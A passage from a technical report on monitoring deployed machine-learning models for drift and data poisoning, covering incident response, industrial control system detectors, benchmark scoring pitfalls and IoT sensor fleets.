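Frequent updates also make poisoning easier because an attacker needs to control less data to poison a whole update. One night of readings from 50 pumps is 1,200 rows, or about 0.3% of a year's data, but an attacker who controls those readings can poison the entire nightly update. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most standard defences assume only a small share of the data is poisoned, so they are poorly suited to continually updated models.

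The NSA guidance recommends regular retraining on the latest data to counter drift. It also calls for cleaning the data before every training run and repeating verification whenever new data enter the model. If a team automates the retraining but not these checks, an attacker can easily use new training data to manipulate the model.

Retraining can also waste labels. In Oda's simulations, retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86% after one kind of concept drift, but when only the inputs had changed, it used 2,000 labels to raise accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. Oda's monitor measures the two kinds of change separately and recommends retraining only for concept drift. If the new data barely overlap with the old, it reports that the two datasets can't be compared and that the team should collect more data.

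The monitor raised no false alarms in 40 simulated runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 9%. But it doesn't detect intent. An attacker who switches labels changes the recorded relation between inputs and answers, which looks like concept drift. The monitor would then recommend retraining, and the team would train the model on the attacker's labels.

Five safeguards reduce the risk:

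- **Quarantine new data.** The operator holds each batch until it has passed the quality checks and the outcomes are in, which takes at least a week for the pumps. The price is a model that is always slightly out of date.
- **Keep a frozen baseline.** The retraining program must not be able to change this copy. A second baseline can follow the seasons, but slow manipulation may show up only against the frozen one.
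- **Compare the old and new models side by side.** Both models receive the same live inputs, but only the old one's predictions count. If the new model disagrees on 1% of cases and most of them involve pump 7, someone should find out why. The comparison also needs recent cases that people have labelled independently. Otherwise a poisoned model may win simply because the test labels contain the same poison.
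- **Require approval.** Someone who can read the comparison decides whether to release the new model. Naveed and colleagues suggest that monitoring software should at first only recommend responses, then carry them out with human approval, and act alone only after it has proved reliable.
- **Keep a version to return to.** The operator needs the old model together with its training data, code and thresholds. If the model retrains every night and the operator keeps seven versions, poison that stays hidden for eight nights will be in all of them.

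### From alarm to recovery

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) notes that significant drift may mean poisoning or just a change in the environment. It sets out a response process for security incidents that also works well when the cause is still unknown. Applied to the pumps, the sequence is as follows:

1. **Confirm.** The team repeats the measurement on fresh readings and checks that the monitor and the baseline are themselves intact. It then works out which pumps and decisions the change affects.
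2. **Contain.** The team pauses retraining and quarantines the suspect data source. The framework advises making forensic copies first, including logs and model weights, because containment can destroy evidence. If a pump might fail dangerously in the meantime, safety comes first, so it is best to have software make the copies automatically. Until the team trusts the model again, technicians can rely on fixed vibration limits.
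3. **Diagnose.** The team collects the outside evidence described above and has people label a sample of recent cases. It should write down a timeline as it goes. Underwood (2021), in *Nothing to Recommend It*, tells a story based on a real outage in which a misbehaving model seriously damaged a company, and even the order of events was unclear.
4. **Roll back, retrain or switch off.** The right choice depends on the diagnosis, as the table below shows. The framework recommends trying to reproduce the attack after the repair, restoring service in stages, and monitoring more closely for a while.
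5. **Report.** The team tells the people who relied on the wrong predictions, and the supplier if its data or model caused the problem. The legal reporting duties described earlier may also apply, and their time limits can expire before the team has finished the other steps. The framework recommends a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident.

| Diagnosis | What to do with the model | What to do with the data |
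|---|---|---|
| Pipeline fault | Suspend it for affected pumps; roll back if it trained on the bad data | Repair the pipeline and correct or discard the bad records |
| Data drift, accuracy unchanged | Keep it | Update the working baseline after a review |
| Concept drift | Retrain it on checked, recent labels | Stop using old records that no longer apply |
| Poisoned training data | Roll back to a version from before the poison | Remove the poison, close the route it took, then retrain |
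| Falsified live readings | Switch it off for affected pumps | Secure the sensors and network; keep the readings out of training |
| Still unknown | Use it only with human checks, or switch it off | Leave the quarantine in place |

Rolling back to last year's model isn't always safe. If the contractor really has switched to a cheaper bearing, the old model will miss the failures that the new one learned to predict. The team should test the old model on recent, independently labelled cases before relying on it.

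### Alarm fatigue and the authority to act

With one attack per 200 alarms and two hours per investigation, the team would spend 400 hours investigating for each attack it found. Checking only abrupt alarms would cut this to about 100 hours, but the team would miss one attack in five. Long before the team finds an attack, staff may stop taking alarms seriously, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

Unnecessary alarms can build up, as they did in the intensive care unit at Mott Children's Hospital. Sepsis alerts there sounded more than twice as often as was desirable, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. Many came after staff had already recognised the illness, and routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of all alerts. Each alert continued until a nurse completed a follow-up form exactly as the software required. The researchers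 warn that nurses may start closing alerts without reading them properly.

Stricter thresholds reduce the number of alarms but delay detection. Grouping related alarms gives the engineer fewer messages without that delay. If one gateway fails, all 25 inputs from every pump behind it may raise an alarm, but the engineer needs only one message about the gateway. Naveed and colleagues list such grouping among the problems that existing tools haven't solved.

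Their review also found little help for teams after an alarm. Finding the root cause was the most commonly reported difficulty, in 31 of the 94 sources. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next, in 30 sources, but only 10 offered any help with them. More sources offered help with measuring drift (18) than reported difficulty with it (9). Because these figures count publications, many of them from vendors, they are better evidence of where tool builders put their effort than of how often teams fail.

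Responsibility is hard to assign because many people depend on the same model. Underwood (2021) observes in *ML Outage Fable* that machine-learning systems tend to span whole organisations and that many incidents first come to light in public. At the water utility, the data team may own the pump model, the maintenance department may act on its warnings, and the security staff may hold the access logs. If nobody has decided who can switch the model off, an engineer who gets an alarm at 3 a.m. will probably wait until morning to act.

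It makes sense to require less approval for stopping a model than for restarting it. The engineer on duty could pause retraining or suspend the model without asking anyone, while returning it to service would require approval from both the model's owner and the maintenance department. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise calls for leadership approval at key stages of recovery. Its table of responsibilities covers who writes, runs and updates response plans, but has no row for switching off a model, so the operator would have to add one.

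Making the model easy to shut down is risky because the utility loses its early warnings while the model is off, and an attacker might set off false alarms to cause that. The operator can limit the damage by suspending the model only for the affected pumps and setting a deadline, say four hours, after which a named manager must decide what to do next. The Coalition's framework recommends practising such decisions every quarter with staff from different departments.

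## How do these methods carry over to industrial control systems?

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. An industrial control system (ICS) is a kind of OT made up of the sensors, controllers and supervisory computers that run a plant or utility. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it can guard against the risks. Most of the monitoring methods described so far also work in a plant, where the laws of physics provide an extra check that a bank or chatbot company lacks. But an error in a plant can make a tank overflow, and fixing a model there takes longer.

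### Where AI runs in a plant

Engineers often describe a plant with the Purdue model, which arranges the plant's devices and networks in levels. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance that CISA published with Australia's cyber agency and seven other agencies on December 3, 2025.

| Level | What it contains | Typical use of AI |
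|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data for models |
| 1: Local controllers | Small industrial computers that open valves and start pumps | Light, pre-trained models that detect local anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: Local supervision | Operators' screens and software for one process | Early signs of faulty equipment |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, production management | Predictive maintenance, advice to operators |
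| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office computers | Language models and agents, analysis of exported plant data |

The pump model belongs at level 3 because it works on stored hourly readings and advises technicians. If it is wrong, the technicians may have days to notice, whereas a level 1 model that sets a valve could do damage within seconds.

A plant may use learned models in two ways. The pump model predicts failures, and a team has to monitor whether it still does so well. An anomaly detector monitors the plant itself and alerts the operator when a fault or an attack makes the readings look abnormal. Detecting a stuck valve provides no evidence about whether the pump model still predicts failures. The detector can also become outdated like any other model, so the team has to monitor it too.

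### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

CISA and its partners ask operators to list every AI component and whatever depends on it, and to log and monitor its inputs and outputs. Operators should also define a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to repair a system or restore it from a backup. For the pump model, the known good state could include the hash of the approved version, the normal range of each input and the usual share of pumps it flags. The AI system should have its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its actions from a technician's.

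The guidance is more cautious about AI that directly influences control than about AI that only makes recommendations. Staff can put a recommendation through the plant's usual procedure for approving changes, but when a model acts directly on equipment, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. CISA therefore advises limiting such control unless a human is in the loop, and adding points where a person has to intervene, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold. This works for decisions that take minutes, but nobody can approve each movement of a valve that has to respond in a fraction of a second, so the limits there have to be automatic.

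According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant, because they can produce plausible but false answers. They mostly belong on the business networks, where they can work with data from the plant. Preferably, the plant sends these data out without giving the outside system a permanent connection back in. This removes one path that an intruder in the office network could take to the controllers, but the intruder could still use a language model to give staff bad advice.

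### Statistical process control on a model's outputs

In one of the guidance's two examples of predictive maintenance, a fictional company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets its conditions in advance: false alarms must be rare, data traffic must not exceed 80% of the network's bandwidth, downtime must fall by 25%, and maintenance costs by 15%. The only risk the example lists is replacing equipment too early. It omits the risk of missing a failure, which could cost far more.

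The other example is about monitoring such a model in use. The model can read plant data but not change anything, and it recommends when to take equipment out of service. Statistical process control, which factories have long used to check their products, flags outliers in the downtime the model predicts. Operators see the results on a dashboard, ideally on the screens they already use. The system logs every input and output with a timestamp, and security staff regularly test it with simulated attacks.

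CISA doesn't specify which statistics to use. The simplest method is a control chart with limits three standard deviations either side of the average. Suppose the pump model's predicted downtime for the fleet averages 40 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 5 hours, so the limits are 25 and 55 hours. If a faulty gateway fills the vibration readings with zeros and the prediction falls to 10 hours, the chart raises an alarm. If the weekly predictions are independent and normally distributed, there is a false alarm in 0.27% of weeks, or about one every seven years. Fifty daily charts, one for each pump, would produce about one false alarm a week.

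Like any check on outputs alone, this chart would miss the switch to cheaper bearings. It would also raise an alarm if many pumps really did wear out at once.

### Returning to control without AI

Under the guidance, operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, with each plant choosing its own values. They should also include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and incident procedures.

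Suppose an AI system adjusts pump speeds to save electricity. The plant could return to its old fixed rule if any of the following happens:

- An input is missing or more than ten seconds old.
- The readings leave the range in which the team tested the model.
- The model requests a speed outside fixed limits.
- The level in the tank crosses a warning line.

The controller should make this switch automatically, and only a person should be able to switch back. Otherwise the plant might alternate between the two every few minutes. The old rule should also start from the pumps' current speed, so that the changeover doesn't cause a pressure surge.

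The fallback can fail for the same reason as the AI. If the level sensor is stuck at a low value, the old rule will also keep filling the tank. An independent float switch that closes the inlet at the maximum level protects against overflow in either case. CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it, so operators should practise switching to the fallback.

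### NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure

*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) announces a profile that will adapt NIST's AI risk framework to critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to cover old equipment, scattered sites, predictable behaviour and fail-safe operation. In one example, operators watch a plant-monitoring system for changes "outside verified regions of validity", meaning conditions in which nobody has confirmed that the model works. If a team has tested a pump model at high flow and in hot weather, but never both together, a hot day with high flow is outside the region even though each reading is within its tested range.

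The concept note contains no tests or thresholds. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will comment on the work. It appears not to have published a draft of the profile as of early December 2026.

### Checking readings against physics

In a water tank, any water that flows in must either flow out or raise the level:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / area of the tank

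Suppose the tank has an area of 20 m², with 60 m³ of water flowing in and 42 m³ flowing out each hour. The level should rise by 0.9 metres an hour, or 15 mm a minute. An attacker who wants the tank to overflow freezes the level reading, so that the controller leaves the inlet valve open. Every sensor still shows a normal value, but the gap between the reported and expected levels grows by 15 mm each minute.

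The operator can apply CUSUM, the running total described earlier, to this mismatch. Assume that ordinary noise gives the mismatch a standard deviation of 10 mm per minute, that the allowance is 0.5 standard deviations and that the alarm level is 8. By the approximation used earlier, false alarms then occur about every two weeks. The detection delay depends on how fast the attacker falsifies the level:

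| Error added per minute | Average time to alarm | Total error by then |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mm | 9 minutes | 130 mm |
| 5 mm | 84 minutes | 420 mm |
| 2.5 mm | 12 hours | 1.8 m |

If the tank has 500 mm to spare, staff have about 25 minutes to close the valve after the alarm for the frozen reading. The slowest attack would succeed long before the alarm. A second level sensor with its own connection would reveal this attack much sooner, because the operator can compare the two readings directly. After 20 minutes they would differ by 50 mm. An attacker who also falsifies the flow readings can make the equation balance again, so checking it makes an attack harder but not impossible.

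Detection delays matter in practice. *GeCos Replacing Experts* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues) mentions an attack on a Texas water facility in which tanks overflowed for up to 45 minutes before anyone detected it.

Writing equations for a whole plant is hard. The best-known test plant is SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore, and a group of experts from the country's Public Utility Board failed to produce a model of it after months of work. Wolsing and colleagues therefore built GeCo, a program that learns the equations from past data. For each sensor, it tries many combinations of other readings and control settings and keeps the formula that fits best. For one of SWaT's tanks, it found

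level now = 1.0 × previous level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

The program wasn't given the tank equation, but its result has the right form, with nearly equal weights for inflow and outflow. GeCo raises an alarm when the accumulated difference between predicted and measured values becomes too large. Each alarm identifies the sensors involved, so an engineer who knows the plant can check it.

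Other programs learn logical rules. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detectors, gives the example that whenever the inlet valve is open, the water level must be below its maximum. To find such rules, the software must first turn continuous readings into labels such as "high" and "low". Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports that researchers at RWTH Aachen University consider this step a weakness. If "high" starts at 800 mm, for example, a rule treats 799 and 801 mm as different conditions, but 801 and 1,200 mm as the same.

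### Few attacks to learn from

A single plant has probably recorded even fewer attacks than pump failures, so most detectors learn only what normal operation looks like and flag deviations from it. If someone labels an attack as normal in the training data, such a detector will accept that attack.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested this with 11 detectors on SWaT data. They added attack readings to the normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the original number, or disturbed some normal readings with noise. The table shows five detectors' F1 scores on clean data and the largest drop in any of the tests:

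| Detector | How it judges a reading | Clean F1 | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error of a neural network that reconstructs sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How isolated the reading is compared with its neighbours | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to similar training readings | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Fit to the main directions of variation | 0.81 | 0.05 |
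| Isolation forest | How few random splits isolate the reading | 0.73 | 0.00 |

When attack readings made up 1% of the training data, the LSTM autoencoder's score fell from 0.88 to 0.44. That is about 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes of data from a plant that records one reading a second. Scores fell most for the neighbour-based methods, because a new attack reading looks normal if the training data contains a similar one. PCA summarises all the data at once, so a few thousand odd rows hardly change the summary.

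The experiment probably exaggerates the damage to the neighbour-based methods. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the readings at random, so neighbouring readings from one attack could appear in both the training and test data. They also didn't design the contamination to defeat any particular detector, and earlier research showed that deliberate poisoning can distort PCA. Even so, an operator who can't be sure of the training data has good reason to accept a slightly lower clean score for a more stable detector.

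### Changing modes, old equipment and slow approval

An industrial plant has many normal operating modes. Readings can change abruptly when staff clean a filter, start a standby pump or switch to another water source, and a detector trained on one mode will raise an alarm in another. The operator can keep a separate baseline for each mode, but just ten on/off valves and pumps allow 1,024 combinations, many of which may never occur in the training data. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) groups readings by equipment state and attributes its lower recall on two datasets to having many groups with few readings.

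Old equipment is harder to monitor. CISA notes that it often lacks standard data formats and computing power. According to *IPAL* (2021), which proposes a common data format for industrial intrusion detection, adding active security measures to a plant can require long downtime or new acceptance tests. Detectors are attractive because they can work on copies of the data without touching the controllers. But Wolsing (2026) points out in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* that two plants are rarely identical, so a detector that works in one may need a lot of adjustment in the next.

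If a controller acts every 100 milliseconds, a model that takes 300 milliseconds to check an action can't approve each one in time. The operator can run the check separately and let it raise an alarm or trigger the fallback, but the controller may have acted three times before the check finishes.

Retraining also takes longer in a plant than in an office. CISA advises testing an AI system for safety effects, as with any other new component, and starting on equipment outside production. If testing and approval take three months and the process changes every month, the approved model is always out of date. In the same guidance, CISA recommends continuously updating models with new plant data but doesn't explain how to reconcile that with thorough testing. A partial solution is to keep the approved model and adjust only its alarm threshold, which may be easier to test.

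### The alarm load

A detector that runs one test a second performs 86,400 tests a day. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the expected number of false alarms is

86,400 × 0.001 ≈ 86 a day

or one every 17 minutes. If the plant suffers one attack a year, staff will see more than 31,000 false alarms for every real one. To get down to one false alarm a day, the operator needs a rate of about 0.001%.

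Grouping related alarms would reduce the number of messages. The operator could also require readings to stay abnormal for a minute before an alarm is raised, which delays detection by a minute. CISA asks operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with how often real problems occur. Operators can then rule out a detector that would raise too many false alarms, even if its results in a research paper look excellent.

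### Very high scores on test data

Researchers mostly test detectors on recordings from a few small test plants. SWaT is the most common. *PhaseNet++* (2026) describes its data as seven days of normal operation followed by four days with 36 attacks. *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* (2020) counts 41 attacks, 18 of which had no observable effect on the process. WADI comes from a water distribution system, HAI from a test plant that combines real equipment with simulation, and BATADAL from a competition to detect attacks on a water distribution network.

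Published F1 scores vary widely. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review, lists two methods that score above 0.97 on both SWaT and WADI. *ASTRO* (2026) reports 0.990 on SWaT and 0.789 on WADI. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI, where three of the 15 attacks change the readings by less than the ordinary noise. On HAI, the contextual digital twin mentioned above scores 0.733 with a precision of 90%, which implies that it found about 62% of the abnormal samples.

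### How a scoring rule rewards guessing

Many studies use a rule called point adjustment, which makes their scores hard to compare with others. If a detector flags a single reading during an attack, the rule counts every reading in that attack as detected, because one alarm may be enough for staff to respond. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the rule raises the F1 score of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) shows that the rule also gives the same recall to an alarm at the start of an attack and one at the end, when a tank may already have overflowed.

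The rule also rewards random guessing. Suppose a program flags 1% of all readings at random. The chance that it hits an attack lasting 600 readings at least once is

1 − 0.99^600 ≈ 99.8%

About 12.2% of the SWaT test readings belong to attacks. If all the attacks were that long, the program would get credit for nearly all of those readings, while its false alarms would cover about 0.9% of all readings. Its precision would be 0.122 / (0.122 + 0.009), or 93%, and its F1 score about 0.96. Without the adjustment, a guesser does best by flagging everything, which gives a precision of 12.2%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.22.

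Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found almost exactly these scores for random guessing when they compared methods on SWaT:

| Method | F1 with point adjustment | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 |
| Anomaly Transformer (a deep neural network) | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 |
| GDN (a neural network that models links between sensors) | 0.866 | 0.810 |
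| Flagging values outside the normal range | 0.234 | 0.231 |

Guessing beat every method when scores were point-adjusted, but PCA, a technique more than a century old, did best when they were not. Sarfraz and colleagues chose each method's threshold using the test labels, as many earlier studies had, so even the lower, unadjusted scores are better than an operator should expect. They argue that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark because it is flawed. Wolsing also criticises the field for favouring complex methods with little justification, and presents simpler detectors that work well.

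Replacing the rule solves only part of the problem. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested newer scores on six other collections of time series. In a single run, random guessing rarely came close to the best real detector on any of them. But some scores rose steeply if a researcher tried several random detectors and reported the best. With affiliation-F1, three tries were enough to reach 90% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the series. Scores based on precision and recall at every threshold were much harder to inflate this way. To judge a result, a reader therefore needs to know both which score the paper uses and how many versions its researchers tried.

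### What a 2026 re-evaluation found

In *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues re-examined the outputs of five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI without point adjustment. They set each detector's threshold so that 99% of the normal training readings stayed below it. On SWaT's later normal readings, four of the detectors raised false alarms about 80% of the time, instead of the expected 1%. GeCo, the detector that learns equations, did so 1.3% of the time.

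At one test a second, an 80% false alarm rate would mean about 69,000 false alarms a day, and even 1.3% would mean about 1,100. In an earlier example, false alarms on SWaT increased over four years, but here the baseline failed within an 11-day recording.

The obvious remedy is to update the baseline. Shi and colleagues recalculated it every hour from the previous 12 hours of data, with a one-hour lag, and paused the updates when there were many alarms. They measured the result by AUC, the probability that a random attack reading gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one (0.5 is equivalent to guessing).

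| Dataset | Detector | AUC with the old baseline | Change after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | GDN | 0.814 | −0.012 |
| SWaT | GeCo | 0.887 | −0.369 |
| WADI | GDN | 0.450 | +0.335 |
| WADI | GeCo | 0.675 | −0.097 |
| HAI | GDN | 0.889 | −0.054 |
| HAI | GeCo | 0.865 | −0.003 |

Updating the detectors on recent data greatly improved GDN's performance on WADI, where it had been worse than guessing, but made GeCo much less accurate on SWaT. One SWaT attack lasts ten hours, so it can fill most of the 12-hour window of data used for an update, and the detector then learns to treat the attack as normal. Pausing the updates did not always prevent this.

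Shi and colleagues got better results by updating only the detectors whose prediction errors had become far larger than the baseline implied. The average AUC was 0.751 without updates, 0.759 with updates for every detector and 0.809 with selective updates. This selection needed no attack labels, but it used the whole recording, which an operator doesn't have while a plant is running. In a small check on BATADAL, the method did not select GDN for an update, and updating would have changed the AUC by at most 0.055. In another check, on short recordings of chemical batches, updating helped in only 5 of the 17 cases the method selected.

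Changing only the threshold sometimes worked very well. For NSIBF, a detector that combines a neural network with a statistical filter, a threshold based on recent scores reduced false alarms on SWaT from about 80% of normal readings to 3.3%, and the detector still caught 71% of attack readings. With the same change, GDN flagged 10.4% of normal readings and caught only 16% of attack readings. A plant that can't quickly get approval for a retrained model could try changing the threshold first, but a threshold that follows recent data can also adapt to a long attack.

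Thresholds can be unreliable even where the baseline holds. On HAI, all five detectors separated attacks from normal readings fairly well, with AUCs from 0.84 to 0.91. Shi and colleagues set a threshold for GDN that should have produced false alarms on 0.5% of normal readings. With their new way of scoring GDN's errors, the actual rate was 2.2%, and the detector caught 72% of attack readings. With a scoring rule like GDN's original one, the rate stayed at 0.5%, but the detector caught only 38%. At one test every ten seconds, the new method would produce about 190 false alarms a day, compared with 44 for the other rule.

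## How do these methods carry over to connected devices?

Connected devices, often called the internet of things (IoT), are networked products such as cameras, meters and sensors. The statistical tests described earlier still work on their data, but most devices can't store or send enough raw readings for these tests, and often nobody maintains the devices. However, a team usually has many devices of the same kind and can check each against the others.

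### Cheap sensors on 5,000 pumps

Suppose the pump operator fits battery-powered vibration and temperature sensors to 5,000 small pumps at remote sites. A sensor that takes 10,000 vibration readings a second, at two bytes each, produces about 1.7 GB a day, far more than it can send over a weak radio link.

Network links also fail, and missing data can be misleading. If cold weather drains the oldest batteries, the sensors that still report may make the fleet look healthier than it is. Numbering the hourly messages helps show why data is missing. If message 45 follows message 41, the network lost three messages, but if message 42 arrives six hours late, the sensor was probably off.

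Fagan, Megas and colleagues (2026) note in *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* that buyers often expect IoT products to last for decades and that makers may face strict cost limits. Over decades, sensors lose calibration, and many owners never check them. Automatic updates can also suddenly change a device's normal behaviour. For example, if new firmware (a device's built-in software) averages a pump's vibration over ten seconds instead of one, the peaks in the data shrink even though the pump runs as before.

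### What a device can compute and send

Teams usually divide monitoring between the device, a gateway (a local computer that passes on messages from nearby devices) and the cloud:

| Place | Suitable work | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Range checks, counts, short recordings | Memory, power, other devices' readings |
| Gateway | Comparing nearby devices, watching network traffic, running small models | The rest of the fleet |
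| Cloud | Comparing the whole fleet, retraining models | Most raw readings, and all data during an outage |

The cheapest summary a device can send is a set of running totals. From the number of readings N, their sum S and the sum of their squares Q, the gateway can compute

mean = S / N and variance = Q / N − (S / N)²

The sensor updates these three numbers with each reading and then deletes the reading. A histogram gives more detail by counting the readings in each of, say, 20 ranges. At four bytes per count, hourly histograms take about 1.9 KB a day, and the gateway can still compute the population stability index from them.

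When something has too many possible values to count separately, such as the network addresses a camera contacts, a device can keep a sketch, which is a small table of approximate counts. In a common type, the count-min sketch, the table might have four rows of 256 counters, which take up 4 KB. For every packet, a hash function picks one counter in each row from the destination address, and the device adds 1 to all four. Other addresses share those counters, so the best estimate for an address is the smallest of its four counts. The estimate can be too high but never too low. After 10,000 packets, the average counter is at 39, so an address that received 3,000 of them is easy to spot.

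All these summaries discard information. If one histogram range runs from 2 to 4 mm/s, a rise in vibration from 2.1 to 3.9 doesn't change the histogram. Ten minutes of violent shaking can produce the same histogram as brief jolts spread over an hour. Like column-by-column tests, separate histograms for each sensor also miss breakdowns in the usual relationship between sensors' readings. Once a sensor has deleted a reading, nobody can label or replay it.

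As a compromise, a sensor can keep its latest raw readings and send them only after an alarm. Ten seconds of vibration data take up 200 KB of memory, which is more than many small controllers can spare, so the recording may have to be shorter. The operator should also collect a few raw recordings at random times, because otherwise the team will have raw data only from around alarms.

### Comparing a device with others of its kind

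A change in one sensor's readings could come from the weather, the pump or the sensor. The operator can narrow this down by tracking

gap = the sensor's reading − the median reading of similar sensors

If every sensor's reading rises by 4 °C on a hot day, the median rises by the same amount, and the gap between each sensor and the median doesn't change. But if one sensor's calibration drifts by 0.1 °C a day, its gap grows by 3 °C in a month.

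Suppose the daily gaps normally have a standard deviation of 1 °C. An alarm at three standard deviations would typically find the faulty sensor after about 19 days, because ordinary variation pushes a daily gap over the limit before the average gap reaches it. It would also raise about 14 false alarms a day across 5,000 sensors. CUSUM, the running total described earlier, would find the drift in about two weeks and raise about 11 false alarms a day, using an allowance of 0.5, an alarm level of 5 and a sum for each direction.

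The sensors in each group have to be similar. A pump in a heated building will always look odd next to pumps outdoors, so the operator should group sensors by model, firmware version and setting. The effect of a firmware update is also easier to identify if the operator installs it on 100 devices first. If the readings change on those 100 and not on the other 4,900, the update is the likely cause, and the new version needs its own baseline.

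Comparing each device with the median can reveal a faulty or tampered unit, but not a problem that affects every device. If all 5,000 sensors come from one batch and lose calibration at the same rate, the median shifts with them. An intruder who controls the update server could also change them all. The operator therefore still needs a fixed baseline and a few sensors of another make that technicians recalibrate regularly.

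### Finding hijacked devices from their traffic

A hijacked device may keep working normally, so its readings show no sign of the attack. The attacker can also make it send false summaries. Its network traffic is harder to hide because the gateway can measure it independently. Attackers often combine hijacked devices into a botnet, a network they control remotely. The Mirai botnet of 2016 used hundreds of thousands of devices to flood targets with traffic (Bhilwarawala, Rongmei and colleagues, 2026, *BRIDGE and TCH-Net*).

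Two systems from 2018 shaped research on detecting such devices. One of them, N-BaIoT, trains a separate autoencoder for each device and, like the detectors described earlier, treats a high reconstruction error as a warning. *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2024) reports that the N-BaIoT dataset covers nine commercial products, including doorbells, baby monitors and security cameras, with 115 statistics for each packet. The N-BaIoT researchers recorded normal traffic right after connecting each device, so the baseline doesn't show the effects of ageing and probably includes few firmware updates. Bhilwarawala and colleagues report that detection was nearly perfect on device types in the training data, but that the method doesn't extend to other types.

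*Kitsune* (2018) presents a lighter system that divides the traffic statistics among several small autoencoders and learns as packets arrive. It runs on one core of a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and performed nearly as well as methods that process all the data at once. Like the plant detectors, though, it treats any attack already under way while it is learning as normal.

### Detectors on unfamiliar networks

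Later tests show that high scores on one network say little about the next. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small attack detectors on one dataset and tested them on two others without retraining. The models took up only 4.7 to 7.9 KB, so size was no obstacle to running them on a device. The last row below, calculated from the share of attacks in each dataset, gives the F1 score for flagging all traffic as an attack:

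| Detector | Original network | Gotham (104 IoT devices) | WUSTL (industrial test system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Simple neural network | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Convolutional network | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| LSTM | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

On the industrial system, no detector beat flagging all traffic. One reason is that the models had learned a shortcut. The decision tree relied most on whether traffic lacked a destination port, as 40.5% of attack traffic did in the original data but less than 0.5% did in either of the other datasets.

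The test was hard because Hakim and colleagues could use only 16 simple inputs that they could build for all three datasets, and one dataset lacked four of those. But other studies found similar drops. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest was 95% accurate on one dataset and 99.8% on another, but below 40% when trained on either and tested on the other. Bhilwarawala and colleagues trained five neural networks on four datasets combined and tested them on a fifth, leaving out each of the five in turn. The networks' average F1 scores on the left-out dataset were between 0.39 and 0.47.

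Labelled data from the new network can help, though not reliably. Hakim and colleagues' decision tree improved from 0.17 to 0.64 with 14,805 labelled examples from Gotham, but their convolutional network didn't improve.

### Detectors that grow old

A detector can also become outdated on the network where it was trained. In *Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift*, Carnier, Lahesoo and Fukuda (2025) simulated traffic streams in which the type of attack changed three times. A random forest trained only on the first attack averaged an F1 score of 0.638, compared with 0.988 for a version that kept learning. The 0.988 score is optimistic because the learning version received the correct label immediately after every prediction.

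In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with real traffic, following 21 types of device in a laboratory for more than two years. Their model identifies the type of device from its traffic, which helps a network operator find products with known weaknesses, but it doesn't detect attacks. The model started with an F1 score of 0.974, declined from mid-2022 and partly recovered in late 2023. The share of traffic it recognised fell for 11 device types, held steady for six, and fell and recovered for four.

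Retraining every week on all new traffic almost eliminated the decline, but it required about 33,000 labels a week. Azizi and colleagues therefore compared cheaper ways to choose which flows (records of single network connections) to label:

| Flows labelled for retraining | Share of traffic | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Those a drift detector flagged | 2.66% | 0.917 |
| Random flows, as many as the detector flagged | 10.15% | 0.965 |
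| Random flows at a fixed rate | 0.1% | 0.897 |
| Random flows, more of them when drift increased | 0.083% | 0.893 |
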